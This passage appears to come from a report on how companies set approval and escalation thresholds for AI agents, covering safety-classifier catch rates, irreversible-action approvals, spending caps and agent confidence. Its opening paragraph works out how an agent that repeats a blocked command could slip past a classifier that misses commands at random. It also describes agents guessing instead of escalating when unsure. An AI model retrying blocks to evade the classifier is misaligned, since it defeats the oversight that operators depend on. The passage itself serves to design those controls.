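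The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's 89% catch rate. If the classifier always misses the same 11% of commands, trying again makes no difference. If it has an 11% chance of missing any command on each try, an agent that repeats a command has about a 30% chance of getting it through within three tries. Anthropic tells the agent not to work around a block, which should help, but a company would have to run the same test cases repeatedly to learn which kind of error the classifier makes.

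Many designs also rely on the agent to ask for help when it is unsure. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that it recognizes some of its uncertainty. But this approach fails when an agent guesses instead of asking.

Suppose two models each receive 200 questions that they can't answer. One guesses on 60% of them, so it gives 120 wrong answers and escalates the other 80 questions. The other guesses on 5%, so it gives 10 wrong answers and escalates 190. Switching between these models would change the number of wrong answers twelvefold even if the company kept the same escalation threshold, so the company should first measure how often each model guesses on the company's tasks.

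### Which quantity to use

For purchases and refunds, the amount of money is the best-supported quantity for setting a threshold, because the company can apply the cost rule to it directly. It doesn't help in setting limits on actions such as sending an email or deleting a file.

Requiring approval for irreversible actions covers those cases and would take little of reviewers' time. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million actions by its business customers' agents, Claude judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need about eight approvals, few enough for someone to read properly. However, Claude didn't have access to the customers' whole systems, and whether a deletion is reversible depends on whether a backup exists. AWS, Anthropic and the World Economic Forum all favor stricter treatment of actions that are hard to undo, but none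 of them reports an experiment comparing this threshold with another.

The argument for limiting cumulative exposure is based mostly on arithmetic and on failures such as Citigroup's. These are the only limits here that cap the damage from an unforeseen fault, because they work without anyone having to recognize which action is wrong. A company can set one from its ordinary records. If all its agents together have never spent more than $8,000 in a day, a hard block at $20,000 would rarely stop legitimate work.

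An agent's confidence in its own work has the weakest support as a basis for a threshold. The programming agents described earlier were confident about most of their failed attempts, and a threshold tuned for one model may fail on another that guesses more often. Using a separate classifier has better support, though most of the evidence comes from companies that sell such classifiers. Until a company has checked an agent's confidence against its own results, it would be safer to escalate more cases when confidence is low, and never to skip a review that another threshold requires because confidence is high.
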